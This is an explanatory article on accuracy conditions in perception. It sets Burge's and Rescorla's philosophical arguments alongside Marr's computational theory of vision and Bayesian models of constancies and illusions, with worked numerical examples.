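# Accuracy conditions in vision science and the case for perceptual representation, in brains and in trained networks

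## What is it for a perceptual state to be accurate or inaccurate?

Vision scientists try to explain how the light that enters an eye leads a person to see a table as square, a wall as white or a bus as large and far away, and why people sometimes see such things wrongly. A perceptual state is the state a person or animal is in when perceiving something; seeing the table as square is one example. The state is accurate if the world is as the state presents it, and inaccurate if it is not.

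That last idea has drawn philosophers to vision science. Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, both at the University of California, Los Angeles, argue that theories of vision explain what people see in terms of states that are right or wrong about the environment, and that anyone who accepts these theories has therefore accepted that the states represent the environment. Other philosophers regard the talk of right and wrong as a convenient way to describe a computation, and some researchers doubt that accuracy is the goal of vision. The dispute also bears on artificial neural networks, which are computer programs trained on examples, because vision scientists now use them as models of the brain.

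### Distal properties and proximal stimuli

A distal property is a property of something in the environment, such as the size of a tree or the colour of its leaves. The proximal stimulus is the pattern of energy that reaches the sense organ. For vision, this is the pattern of light on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. People rely on distal properties to steer, reach and choose, but the visual system starts with only proximal stimuli, which do not determine the distal properties.

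Size is the simplest example of this. An object's visual angle is the angle between the lines that run from its two ends to the eye, and it determines the size of the image the object casts. The textbook *Visual space perception* gives the relation as tan α = S/D, where α is the visual angle, S the object's size and D its distance. For a 1-metre post at 10 metres, S/D is 0.1, which gives an angle of about 5.7 degrees. A 2-metre post at 20 metres has the same visual angle, as do a 10-centimetre stick at 1 metre and a 100-metre tower at 1 kilometre. The angle fixes only the ratio of size to distance, because size and distance are two unknowns in a single equation.

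Colour and shape raise the same difficulty. The light a surface sends to the eye depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. A pale surface that reflects 80 per cent of 100 units of light sends back 80 units, and so does a dark one that reflects 20 per cent of 400 units. For shape, Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* describes a walk around a square table. Each image on the walker's retina could have come from a table of some other shape, and the whole series of images could have come from a table that changed shape as the walker moved.

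Burge calls this the underdetermination problem and considers it the central problem of the psychology of perception. He set it out in a lecture first given in Lisbon in 2009, which Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese in *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*. Optics and geometry determine how a three-dimensional scene projects onto a two-dimensional surface, but no calculation can recover a single scene from the image. Further inputs can narrow the options. For instance, the angle at which the two eyes turn inward varies with the distance of a near object. But Burge holds that the problem remains even when such inputs are included.

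### Constancy and illusion

Even so, people mostly see sizes, shapes and colours as stable. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to perceive a distal property as much the same while the proximal stimulus changes. A Hanover College teaching page on size constancy gives the example of a friend who stands first 6 feet away and then 3. By the formula above, halving the distance doubles S/D, so the friend's retinal image roughly doubles in height, but nobody sees the friend double in size. Sperandio and Chouinard, in *The mechanisms of size constancy*, explore the explanation that the brain combines the retinal image with cues to distance. The capacity has limits, however, and cars on the ground look like toys from a climbing aeroplane.

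An illusion is a case in which someone perceives a thing as having a property, or a place, that it does not have. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* has the example of a person who looks into a mirror without realising it and seems to see a red fish straight ahead. There is a red fish, but it is behind the viewer. The light arrives from the mirror much as it would have arrived from a fish in front, and this is the general pattern that Burge describes in the lecture: an abnormal cause produces the same kind of proximal stimulation as the normal cause does, and the perceptual state that follows is the one that suits the normal cause. Constancy and illusion thus have a common root. If many scenes could have produced an image, and the visual system responds as though to the usual one, then the person will see correctly on most occasions and wrongly on the odd one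 where the cause is unusual. (The most developed accounts of how this happens treat it as Bayesian inference, a way of weighing possible causes by their probability.)

### Content, vehicle and accuracy condition

The content of a perceptual state is what the state represents. The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, whereas the content of a newspaper story is what readers learn from it. According to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers of perception mostly use the word in the newspaper sense, as this section does. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. A printed story's vehicle is ink on paper, but a screen can carry the same story. In vision, the vehicle is presumably a pattern of brain activity. A vehicle need not resemble its content, so a brain state can represent a lime as green without being green itself.

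An accuracy condition is what the world must be like for a perceptual state to be correct. If a fish looks blue to someone, that person's perceptual state is accurate only if the fish is blue. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), gives the corresponding condition for size, which is that the state is correct only if the object is the size the perceptual system has estimated it to be. A state's content determines its accuracy condition, whether or not the world meets that condition. An illusory state therefore has content as much as an accurate one does, just as a false newspaper story is still about something.

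Philosophers also use the term "veridicality condition", which differs slightly from "accuracy condition". In *Entitlement* (2020), Burge distinguishes two kinds of veridicality, truth for beliefs and accuracy for perceptual states. He does so because perceptual states, unlike beliefs, do not have the structure of a proposition, which is the kind of thing a whole sentence expresses.

Many states have no accuracy condition. Adams and Maher imagine a man hunting for scorpions in the desert who nets a plastic one. His visual experience was inaccurate. He then sits on a real scorpion and feels a sharp pain, which it makes no sense to call accurate or inaccurate. A thing can also mislead people without having an accuracy condition. As the encyclopedia entry observes, a car in a driveway may lead the neighbours to think that its owner is at home when the owner is out, but that does not make the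 car inaccurate.

The fact that the senses mislead us does not by itself show that perceptual states are inaccurate. The entry supports that further claim by appealing to the intuition that an experience of a red fish as blue is inaccurate. Some philosophers resist this step. Charles Travis holds that experience only presents a person's surroundings, and that the person can be right or wrong only when they then take those surroundings to be one way or another. Intuitions about conscious experience will probably not settle the matter, and Burge does not rest his case on them. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says armchair reflection is limited because too much of perception happens unconsciously, and too fast, for introspection to reach it. He bases his case on the explanations that scientists give.

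### Correlation and registration

Those explanations contain many states that vary reliably with something in the environment, but reliable variation may not be enough for representation. Suppose a thermometer hangs outside a kitchen window, and the morning sun heats it so that it reads 35 degrees while the air is at 25. The liquid stands exactly where the heat of the bulb has pushed it. The reading is wrong for someone who wants to know the air temperature, but right for someone who wants to know how hot a small glass object gets on that sunny wall. People painted the scale, and whether the reading is an error depends on the purpose of the person who consults it.

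Burge calls this kind of relation information registration, or registration for short. At minimum, registration is a statistical correlation between a type of state and a type of thing. Theorists often add that the thing causes the state, and sometimes also that the correlation serves a biological function. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge applies the term to the sensitivity of plants to light, of single-celled paramecia to chemicals, and of a water pump to the water level. He thinks the human sense of saltiness is registration too. Many biologists and psychologists call all of this "representation". Burge does not forbid the usage, but he thinks it adds nothing to the statistical, causal and functional facts and obscures the distinction between states that have accuracy conditions and states that don't.

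A state that merely correlates with its causes has no obvious way to be wrong. Adams and Maher explain the standard objection with the example of a fossil, whose shape carries information about the bone that left it. The fossil can indicate only what in fact shaped it. If a palaeontologist mistakes some of the surrounding rock for fossil and concludes that the bone was larger than it was, the mistake is the palaeontologist's. A looser, statistical correlation allows exceptions, but if a state occurs with some feature on 95 occasions out of 100, the other five only lower the correlation, which does not make them incorrect.

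Suppose someone sees a green cube in daylight and, on another day, a white cube that looks just the same under a green lamp. The same type of visual state occurs both times. If that state represents whatever it reliably goes with, the best candidate is a broad one, "green cube in daylight or white cube under green light", and the second sighting was correct. To say that the viewer saw the white cube wrongly, we have to hold that the state represents green surfaces even when none is present. Correlation alone does not justify that narrower reading. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, have tried to derive it from correlations with extra conditions attached, but whether any such attempt works is still disputed.

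### Usefulness

The usual remedy is to add a function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped the ancestors of present animals survive, and a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, a sensory state might have the function of indicating something, and go wrong when it occurs without that thing. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed theories of this type. Adams and Maher point out that on such theories even a shiver can go wrong, because shivering has the function of indicating a drop in core body temperature and can occur without one.

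Burge grants that this is a kind of failure but denies that it is inaccuracy. He says in the interview that perception's task is "to get something right, not to get something done". In *Entitlement*, he argues that any state with an accuracy condition could be inaccurate and useful, or accurate and harmful. For example, a child who sees the white cube as green can still fetch it, stand on it and reach the shelf. A review of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports a more serious example, in which an animal's predator detector fires too often. The false alarms might make the animal stronger and more agile, and so raise its chances of survival, but they would still be false.

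A perceptual state can also be inaccurate without any malfunction or misuse. Burge calls this brute error, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains. Under a green lamp, a person whose visual system is healthy and working normally may still see a white cube as green.

These cases show that a state's accuracy and its benefit to the animal can diverge on a particular occasion. They are weaker evidence that no notion of function could account for accuracy. A defender of Dretske can reply that the detector has the function of indicating predators, and that a false alarm fails at that task even if the exercise did the animal good. Burge answers, in a passage the review quotes, that detection as such is not a biological function; only its contribution to the animal's response and survival is. Philosophers remain divided on this. The cases do support a distinction between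 registering a thing and representing it, since only a state that represents has a condition under which it is correct. They do not settle which actual sensory states represent, and Burge proposes looking for perceptual constancies to decide this.

### Three questions about the science

With the terms in place, the dispute over vision science divides into three questions, which are easy to run together.

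One question is whether vision scientists use accuracy conditions in their explanations. Their vocabulary does not settle this. Rescorla admits that researchers who build Bayesian models never write "veridicality-condition" and instead speak of random variables and probability distributions. He argues that accuracy conditions are still central to their work, because the researchers identify the states in their models by the sizes, speeds or shapes that those states concern. Conversely, scientists often use the word "representation" for what Burge would count as registration, so the word alone does not show that they are attributing accuracy conditions.

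A second question is whether the explanations need accuracy conditions. Burge compares vision science with astronomy. One could treat a planet's orbital state as representing, more or less accurately, its normal path around the sun, but astronomers lose nothing by leaving that idea out. The similar test for vision is whether an account of constancy or illusion would still explain as much if we replaced every mention of accuracy with correlations, biological functions, neural activity or bare computation. Burge thinks it would not. Eliminativist philosophers allied with Patricia or Paul Churchland, and a number of scientists, expect that the science of the mind can manage without representation.

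The third question is whether needing accuracy conditions shows that they are real, meaning that perceptual states have them whether or not anyone describes the states that way. Burge takes science to be the best guide to what kinds of thing exist, so he treats an indispensable role in a mature science as a powerful reason to say yes. But scientists also rely on assumptions they do not believe, as when physicists calculate orbits as if all of a planet's mass sat at one point. Rescorla therefore argues separately for realism about Bayesian models. He holds that when such a model explains well, there is good reason to think it describes actual mental states at least approximately. Someone who regards even the best models only as tools for predicting behaviour could agree with him about the first two questions and still reject this realism.

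## What does Marr's theory say vision computes?

Much of the philosophical argument over accuracy in vision science started from the theory in David Marr's posthumous book *Vision* (1982). Marr had worked on the brain and grown dissatisfied with attempts to explain vision by recording from nerve cells. Physiologists had reported cells that responded to the sight of a hand, but the discovery did not show how a cell could do this, and nobody could use it to write a program that detected hands.

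### Three levels of explanation

Marr proposed that to understand an information-processing system, we have to explain it at three levels. The top level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the system computes and why. The middle level covers how the system encodes its input and output, and the algorithm that turns one into the other. The bottom level covers the physical machinery.

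Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. It does so because addition fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for them in two piles comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition. A register that multiplied would charge 12 dollars for a 3-dollar loaf and a 4-dollar cheese, and a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero. None of this depends on the lower levels. The register may use decimal or binary digits, and a child with a pencil can follow the same steps as its circuits.

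The "why" matters more in vision, because different scenes can produce the same images. Marr wrote that the task is to "reliably derive properties of the world from images of it". A theory of vision therefore has to state which function the visual system computes and which facts about our surroundings make that function a good way to recover sizes, shapes or distances. Tyler Burge and the vision scientist Johannes Burge still describe the field in much these terms in *Shape, Perspective, & What Is and Is Not Perceived* (2022).

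Marr did not think that all vision recovers such properties. A housefly chases other flies using a system that responds to where a small moving patch lies in its field of view and how fast the patch crosses it. The system is tuned for a fly a few inches away, so the housefly sometimes chases a falling leaf or a distant elephant. Marr thought it very unlikely that a fly has any explicit representation of the surfaces around it. He thought human vision works in stages towards a description of the shapes and positions of things. Researchers in "active vision", who study looking as part of acting, later questioned that goal. Marr's contrast between fly and human vision resembles Burge's distinction between registration and perception, but Marr also called the fly's states, and even the image itself, "representations".

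### Edge detection

In Marr's theory, an early stage of vision finds the places where image brightness changes sharply. Marr and Hildreth (1980) worked out this stage in detail in *Theory of Edge Detection*. The computation starts with a grid of light intensities, blurs it, and then takes a second derivative, which measures how quickly the rate of change in intensity is itself changing.

A row of six intensities shows how the second derivative finds an edge:

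10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50

The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The differences between those differences are 0, 40, −40, 0. This second series changes from positive to negative where the intensity jumps, between the third and fourth positions. Marr and Hildreth called such a change of sign a zero-crossing.

Blurring is necessary because images contain changes at many scales. A fine weave might give the intensities 10, 12, 10, 12, 10, 12. The second differences are −4, 4, −4, 4, with a zero-crossing between every pair of neighbours. A simple blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Away from the ends of the row, every value becomes 11 and the zero-crossings disappear. The same blur turns the first row into 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, and its second differences, 10, 10, −10, −10, still change sign in the same place.

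In two dimensions, Marr and Hildreth blurred with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve familiar from statistics. They wanted a filter that would remove fine detail thoroughly but would also make each blurred value depend only on nearby points, because the marks, creases and shadows that cause changes in an image are themselves local. The two demands pull against each other, and the Gaussian gives the best compromise. For the second derivative they used the Laplacian, written ∇², which responds to changes in every direction. A single filter combines both operations, the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

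∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the centre of the filter, and σ sets the width of the blur. The formula gives each distance a weight, which is negative at the centre, zero at r = √2σ, and positive in a ring beyond, fading towards zero farther out. To apply the filter at a point, one centres it there, multiplies each intensity by the corresponding weight, and adds up the results. On an evenly bright patch, the weights cancel and the sum is zero. Across a step in brightness, the sum is positive on the darker side and negative on the brighter side, so a zero-crossing marks the step.

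So far, zero-crossings are only the result of arithmetic on an image. Marr wrote that "we have no right to call these edges", because the word suggests a physical boundary. To justify the word, he relied on a fact about the world. Filters with narrow and wide blurs need not give zero-crossings in the same place, but they usually do if one local thing, such as a crease, has caused the change in the image. Marr therefore proposed the spatial coincidence assumption: when filters of neighbouring sizes give zero-crossings with the same position and orientation, a single physical phenomenon is responsible.

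The same zero-crossing can have different physical causes. Marr and Hildreth list changes in illumination, in reflectance, and in the distance or orientation of a surface. For example, if a wall reflects half of the light it receives, and 100 units fall on its sunlit part and 20 on the part in shadow, the eye receives 50 units from one side and 10 from the other. The eye receives the same amounts from an evenly lit scene in which 100 units fall on a background that reflects 50 per cent and 100 on a dark object that reflects 10 per cent. The row of intensities is the same in both cases, so everything the filter computes from it is the same too.

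Marr also suggested how the brain might do this. Some cells in the retina respond best to a bright spot surrounded by dark, and others to a dark spot surrounded by light. He proposed that these cells carry the positive and negative parts of the filter's output. At a zero-crossing, a cell of one type is active beside a cell of the other, so a third cell that fires only when both are active could detect the zero-crossing. This part of the theory is less secure. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, Marr's former student Shimon Ullman wrote that scientists were almost as far from fully understanding what the first visual areas of the cortex compute as they had been thirty years earlier.

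### Stereo vision

Assumptions about the world play a larger role in Marr's account of depth perception. An object's image falls at slightly different positions in the two eyes, and this difference, called disparity, depends on the object's distance. To measure disparity, the visual system must pair each mark in one image with the mark in the other that came from the same point in the scene.

Suppose each eye receives a row of four identical dots. Any dot on the left could go with any dot on the right, which makes 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio narrowed the choice with two constraints. The uniqueness constraint is that a mark in one image matches at most one mark in the other, because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time. This leaves 24 ways to pair off all four dots. Matching the dots in order, first with first and so on, puts them side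 by side at one distance. Matching them in reverse order, first with last and so on, puts them in a line running away from the viewer. The continuity constraint is that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because matter holds together in objects with mostly smooth surfaces. This constraint favours the side-by-side arrangement, which is what people see.

Marr argues that the two constraints are enough to find the correct matches, provided that only similar marks may match and the scene has enough detail. If black dots are scattered at random over a tenth of a surface's positions, then at the correct depth every dot matches its counterpart in the other image, giving a match at one position in 10. At a wrong depth, a dot in one image lines up with an unrelated dot in the other at only about one position in 100. Over a large enough patch of roughly constant depth, the correct matches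 will greatly outnumber the false ones. The argument does not apply to a snowstorm, where neighbouring flakes can be at very different distances.

Marr thought that rival programs went wrong because their designers had not worked out what is physically possible. Several of them ruled out two surfaces in the same direction from the viewer, but someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom.

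Marr and Poggio's first algorithm was a network with one simple unit for each possible match. Units for conflicting matches inhibited one another, and units for neighbouring matches at the same depth excited one another. The network could recover the hidden shape from a random-dot stereogram, a pair of dot patterns that look meaningless singly but show a shape in depth when each eye views one of them. But experiments on human viewers persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain does something else. For example, people seem to need eye movements to see depth in complex stereograms, whereas the network worked without them. In 1979 they published a different algorithm but kept the same computational theory. The first network also shows that an "assumption" in this theory may be just a pattern of connections, since the network assumed that surfaces are smooth through its excitatory connections, without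 storing a sentence to that effect.

### Structure from motion

Ullman treated motion in the same way. One of his demonstrations is a film of dots on two invisible cylinders, one inside the other, that turn in opposite directions. Each frame looks like a random scatter of dots, but when the film runs, viewers see the two cylinders. Infinitely many arrangements of moving dots could have produced the same frames, including a swarm that constantly changed shape.

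Ullman's solution was to look for a rigid object. He proved that three views of four points are enough to determine their three-dimensional arrangement, except that near and far can be swapped, if the points stay at fixed distances from one another and do not all lie in one plane. The theorem assumes that the lines of sight are parallel, as they nearly are for a distant object, and that the points in each view have already been matched with those in the next.

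Counting unknowns makes the result plausible. If one of the four points is the origin, the other three have three coordinates each, which gives nine unknowns. The rotations from the first view to the second and from the first to the third take three numbers each, which brings the total to 15. Each view gives two coordinates for each of the three points, or six measurements. Two views therefore give 12 measurements, which is fewer than the 15 unknowns, and three views give 18.

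The spare measurements provide a check, because the equations will almost never have a solution if the points are not moving rigidly. A solution is therefore good evidence of a rigid object. Ullman's rigidity assumption is that whenever a changing image has a unique interpretation as a moving rigid body, a moving rigid body caused it. The assumption could be false in a particular case, because a swarm could by chance move as a rigid body would. Marr expected errors where assumptions of this sort fail. He used similar assumptions to explain how we perceive silhouettes, and wrote that a surface that violates them should appear to have a different shape from its actual one. An example is a pair of hands casting the shadow of a rabbit on a wall.

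### Cracks and shadows

All of these explanations depend on facts about the environment: marks are local, surfaces are mostly smooth, and many objects are rigid. Burge further argued in 1986 that, in Marr's theory, what a visual state represents depends partly on the environment, so two people could be physically alike yet be in different perceptual states.

This contradicted what philosophers call individualism, the doctrine that people who are physically identical are also psychologically identical. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan, 1991) reports that computational psychologists widely held this doctrine. Burge advised philosophers to test it against the way psychologists actually classify mental states, and Francescotti recounts that supporters of Burge's position often used Marr's theory as their test case. *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* notes that Patricia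 Kitcher and Martin Davies also read Marr as Burge did.

In Burge's thought experiment, a woman in our world has a type of visual state that is normally caused by light from a small shadow and represents a shadow. Occasionally a crack of the same size produces the same pattern of light, and she wrongly sees the crack as a shadow. A second world has different optical laws, so that there are no shadows of this kind and cracks normally cause the state. The woman's physical duplicate there has received the same stimulation all her life, and her brain has processed it in the same way. Burge holds that the duplicate's state represents a crack, so she sees correctly when a crack causes it. The cracks and shadows are small so that mistaking one for the other makes little difference to anyone's survival.

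The argument depends on the premise that a state's normal causes help determine its content. Burge thought Marr's theory supplied this premise. The theory treats the visual system as solving a problem about objective physical properties, and it explains the solution by the system's fit with its normal environment. Some of Marr's own remarks also support this reading. Discussing illusions such as the stick that looks bent in water, he wrote that our perceptual processing usually "delivers a true description of what is there", although evolution has not equipped it to correct for refraction.

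Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that a single, broader content fits both worlds. He called it "crackdow", a term that applies to both cracks and shadows of the relevant size. The woman and her duplicate would both represent a crackdow, so they would be psychologically as well as physically alike. On Segal's reading of Marr's practice, a theorist chooses a content by asking what information the earlier stages could have extracted from the image, and what the person's later processing and behaviour require. The woman and her duplicate process the light and respond to it in the same way, so Segal thought that giving them different contents would explain nothing further.

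Marr's account of the early stages of vision fits Segal's view better. The spatial coincidence assumption justifies concluding that there is a change in "reflectance, illumination, depth, or surface orientation". A shadow is a change in illumination and a crack is a change in depth, so the edge Marr describes is already close to a crackdow. Burge has more support from the later stages. Marr wrote that the purpose of early vision is to sort out which changes in the image have which causes, and the next description in his sequence, the 2½-D sketch, specifies the distance and orientation of surfaces. A state that represents a sudden change in distance would be correct for a crack but incorrect for a flat shadow. Segal could broaden that content too, but he would then be replacing Marr's description rather than reporting it. Marr never discusses physical duplicates in different worlds, so the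 matter can't be settled from his text alone.

Segal's approach also needs a limit, since a state whose content covered all its possible causes could never be inaccurate, as with the green and white cubes. Burge's argument has a different gap. *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision* assigns the constraints to the "why" half of Marr's top level, and an explanation of why a computation succeeds does not by itself determine what its states are about. A sundial moved from London to Sydney no longer tells the right time, though the dial itself is unchanged. Burge therefore needs a reason to think that a visual state's content would change with its surroundings, rather than stay the same and become false. *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* grants that Burge captured something important about Marr's constraints but calls the account "misleadingly incomplete".

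According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge replaced his 1986 argument for his view with a new one in 2010. The new argument is that no creature could have perceptual states about an environment without causal relations between such creatures and an environment. He thinks we can know this without experiment, but leaves it to science to establish that perceptual states exist.

Burge and Segal agree that the states in Marr's theory have accuracy conditions, but they disagree about whether the woman who looks at a crack is wrong, because they disagree about what her state represents. Others reject the assumption that Burge and Segal share. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* identifies Marr's filter by the mathematical function it computes, and Noam Chomsky regards talk of what the theory's states represent as informal commentary.

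## How does a Bayesian model explain constancies and illusions?

Marr's constraints, such as the smoothness of surfaces, hold in most places but not everywhere. A Bayesian model expresses this with probabilities, so an assumption can be strong or weak and sensory evidence can outweigh it. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) trace the approach to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that what we perceive is our best guess about the world, given the evidence of the senses and our past experience. They add that a precise version of this idea has to specify what makes a guess the best one and how past experience influences it.

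### From an image to an estimate

Let s be a distal property, such as the reflectance of a surface (the share of light it reflects), and let x be the sensory input. Bayes' rule is:

P(s | x) = P(x | s) × P(s) / P(x)

The prior, P(s), is the probability of each value of s before the input arrives. The likelihood, P(x | s), is the probability of the input given each value of s, and it depends on how light travels and on random noise in the eye and brain. The posterior, P(s | x), is the probability of each value of s after the input arrives. Dividing by P(x), the overall probability of the input, only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

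A posterior spreads probability over several values, but a person usually sees a surface as having one shade. The model therefore also needs a loss function, a rule that scores how bad each estimate would be for each true value. For every possible estimate, the model averages the loss over the posterior, then outputs the estimate with the lowest average.

A common loss function is squared error, (s − a)², where a is the estimate. It treats an error of 2 as four times as bad as an error of 1. If m is the mean of the posterior, then:

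average of (s − a)² = average of (s − m)² + (m − a)²

Expanding the square also gives a term that contains s − m, but it drops out because s − m averages to zero. The first term on the right is the spread of the posterior, which doesn't depend on the estimate. The second term is zero only if a = m, so the posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error. Other loss functions lead to other estimates. If every wrong estimate is equally bad, however close it is to the true value, the best estimate is the most probable value.

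### White paper and a painted shadow

Suppose a room contains only white paper, with a reflectance of 0.8, and grey paper, with a reflectance of 0.4. The light is 200 units in the open and 100 in the shade. White paper reflects 160 units in the open and 80 in the shade, and grey paper reflects 80 in the open and 40 in the shade. An input of 80 units therefore has two possible causes, white paper in the shade and grey paper in the open.

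The rest of the scene may help. Shadows often have soft edges, for example, and a visual system could use a soft edge as a cue. Let the cue appear with probability 0.9 when the paper is in the shade and 0.2 when it is not, and let the two causes have equal priors. When the cue is present, the posterior for white paper in the shade is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A model that chooses the most probable value will estimate a reflectance of 0.8. If someone carries the white paper from the open into the shade, the light it reflects drops from 160 units to 80, but the estimate stays at 0.8, which is a perceptual constancy. The model usually gets grey paper in the open right too, because the cue is usually missing there, and without it the posterior for grey is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89.

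Now suppose the grey paper lies in the open and someone has painted a soft-edged shadow around it. The eye receives 80 units and the cue, just as it did from the white paper in the shade. The system does the same computation, so the posterior for white is again 0.82 and the estimate is again 0.8, but this paper's reflectance is 0.4. If the model's probabilities match those in the room, the estimate will be right on about 82 of every 100 occasions when this input occurs, and no other way of choosing between the papers would be right more often.

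With a squared-error loss, the estimate would instead be 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.4, or about 0.73. The white paper would look slightly darker in the shade than in the open, and the grey paper with the painted shadow would look much too light. So the choice of loss function is part of the modeller's hypothesis about what people see.

### Why low-contrast patterns look slow

Speed varies continuously, so in a model of motion perception the prior and the likelihood are curves. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 degrees of visual angle per second, with negative values for motion in the opposite direction. This makes slow motion more probable than fast motion. If the noise in the measurement is also Gaussian, the posterior mean is:

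estimate = measured speed × 4² / (4² + noise²)

For a measured speed of 8 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is 8 × 16/20, or 6.4. If the noise rises to 4, the estimate falls to 8 × 16/32, or 4.0. Low contrast makes the measurement noisier, so a faint pattern should look slower than a bold one moving at the same speed. Experiments have found this, and Weiss and colleagues suggest it may be why drivers speed up in fog.

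Although biased, this estimate is optimal on average if speeds in the world follow the prior. An observer who used each raw measurement as the estimate would have an average squared error of 4 with the smaller noise and 16 with the larger. The posterior mean reduces these to 3.2 and 8. It is less accurate for fast objects but more accurate for slow ones, which are more common.

Weiss and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of this model, which estimates direction as well as speed. Direction is hard to measure from a straight edge because nothing in the middle of the edge changes when it slides along its own length. Only motion at right angles to the edge is visible there. In one of their examples, a thin, slanted rhombus moves horizontally. People see this motion correctly at high contrast, but at low contrast they see the rhombus move diagonally. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally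 at both contrasts.

Earlier theories offered separate rules for combining the motions of the edges. One rule finds the single velocity consistent with all of them, which gives the true horizontal motion. Another averages the motions at right angles to the edges, which gives diagonal motion. Each rule accounts for some of the cases, but a theory that used both would have to explain when the visual system switches between them.

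The Bayesian model does not need a switch. In a thin rhombus, all four edges are nearly parallel. If they lie at about 45 degrees to the horizontal, horizontal motion consists of equal amounts of motion across the edges and along them. The image gives good evidence about the motion across the edges but poor evidence about the motion along them. At low contrast, the prior might leave 80 per cent of the motion across the edges but only 10 per cent of the motion along them, and the estimate would then point about 38 degrees away from the horizontal. At high contrast, there is so little noise that the prior would leave most of the motion in both directions. In a fat rhombus, the edges face in clearly different directions, so the image gives good evidence about motion in every direction.

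To test this, Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a computer mouse. As the rhombuses got fatter, the perceived direction changed gradually from diagonal to nearly horizontal, much as the model predicted. The researchers fit the model to the data by hand, adjusting its one free parameter, the ratio of the measurement noise to the width of the prior. The model still predicted the same pattern when they made this ratio ten times larger or smaller, and no value of it would make the model predict that people judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones.

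Weiss and colleagues also compared the model with data from six earlier experiments on moving lines and striped patterns. In one, slanted lines moved upwards, but the component of their motion at right angles to the lines was downwards. At low contrast, both people and the model got the direction right far less often than chance. The researchers concluded that many motion illusions come from "a coherent computational strategy that is optimal under reasonable assumptions".

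The model was better at predicting the direction of these effects than their exact size. When people compare the speeds of two patterns, the result depends mostly on the ratio of the contrasts and very little on the overall contrast. The model reproduced this only after the researchers added a step that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast. They also assumed a Gaussian prior without direct evidence for its shape. Seriès and Seitz, in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, report that Stocker and Simoncelli later inferred the prior from individual people's judgements and found that it gave fast speeds much more probability than a Gaussian does.

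### Combining sight and touch

The hand-set number weakens the evidence from the rhombuses. Ernst and Banks (2002) avoided this problem in an experiment on sight and touch by measuring everything the model needed in advance. If each sense gives an independent estimate with Gaussian noise, and the prior is flat, then the best estimate is a weighted average. The weight for sight is:

(1 / variance of sight) / (1 / variance of sight + 1 / variance of touch)

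Ernst and Banks had four people judge which of two horizontal ridges was taller. One ridge, the standard, was 55 millimetres tall. A display of random dots showed the ridge in depth, while two motorised devices pushed back against the finger and thumb so that the person seemed to grip it. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by shifting the dots at random towards or away from the viewer. The range of these shifts was 0, 67, 133 or 200 per cent of the 3-centimetre step between the ridge and its background.

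They first measured each sense alone. The threshold was the difference in height at which people chose the taller ridge 84 per cent of the time. It was about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height for touch, and for sight it rose from 4 per cent with the clear display to 20 per cent with the noisiest. The variance of each sense's estimates is proportional to the square of its threshold, so these figures determine the weights. Sight should have a weight of about 0.82 with the clear display, since 8.5² / (8.5² + 4²) ≈ 0.82, and about 0.15 with the noisiest.

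Ernst and Banks then made the two senses disagree by up to 6 millimetres. If a ridge looks 58 millimetres tall but feels 52, these weights predict that people will judge it to be about 56.9 with the clear display and 52.9 with the noisiest. People's judgements were close to these predictions. Their thresholds with both senses were also close to the predicted values, which were lower than the thresholds for either sense alone. Nobody noticed the conflicts. The noise varied at random from trial to trial, so people must have set the weights during the one second that each ridge was present.

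This is stronger evidence than the fit to the rhombuses, since people's judgements with one sense predicted their judgements with two. But with a flat prior, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, so the experiment shows that people weigh evidence by its reliability but doesn't show whether they use a prior. Ernst and Banks point out that the brain need not calculate variances. If a group of visual neurons and a group of touch neurons each respond most strongly to a particular height, multiplying the two patterns of response gives a peak in about the right place.

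### Retraining the light-from-above assumption

Attempts to change priors provide better evidence about them. Mazzilli and Schofield's *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases* gives the example of a photograph of a dip lit from below, which often looks like a bump lit from above. The two scenes produce the same shading. The usual Bayesian explanation is that the prior gives overhead light a higher probability, which makes a bump more probable than a dip.

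Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tested whether experience could change this prior. People looked with one eye at shaded disks in various orientations and reported whether each was convex or concave. From the orientations that looked convex, the researchers worked out where each person assumed the light to be, which was roughly overhead. During training, people could also touch the disks, which felt as they would if the light came from a direction 30 degrees away from the one the person had assumed. When people judged by sight alone again, their assumed light direction had moved towards the trained one. The training also changed their judgements in a separate task about how light or dark a surface was. Seriès and Seitz contrast this with a 1970 experiment in which chickens raised with light from below interpreted shadows just as other chickens did.

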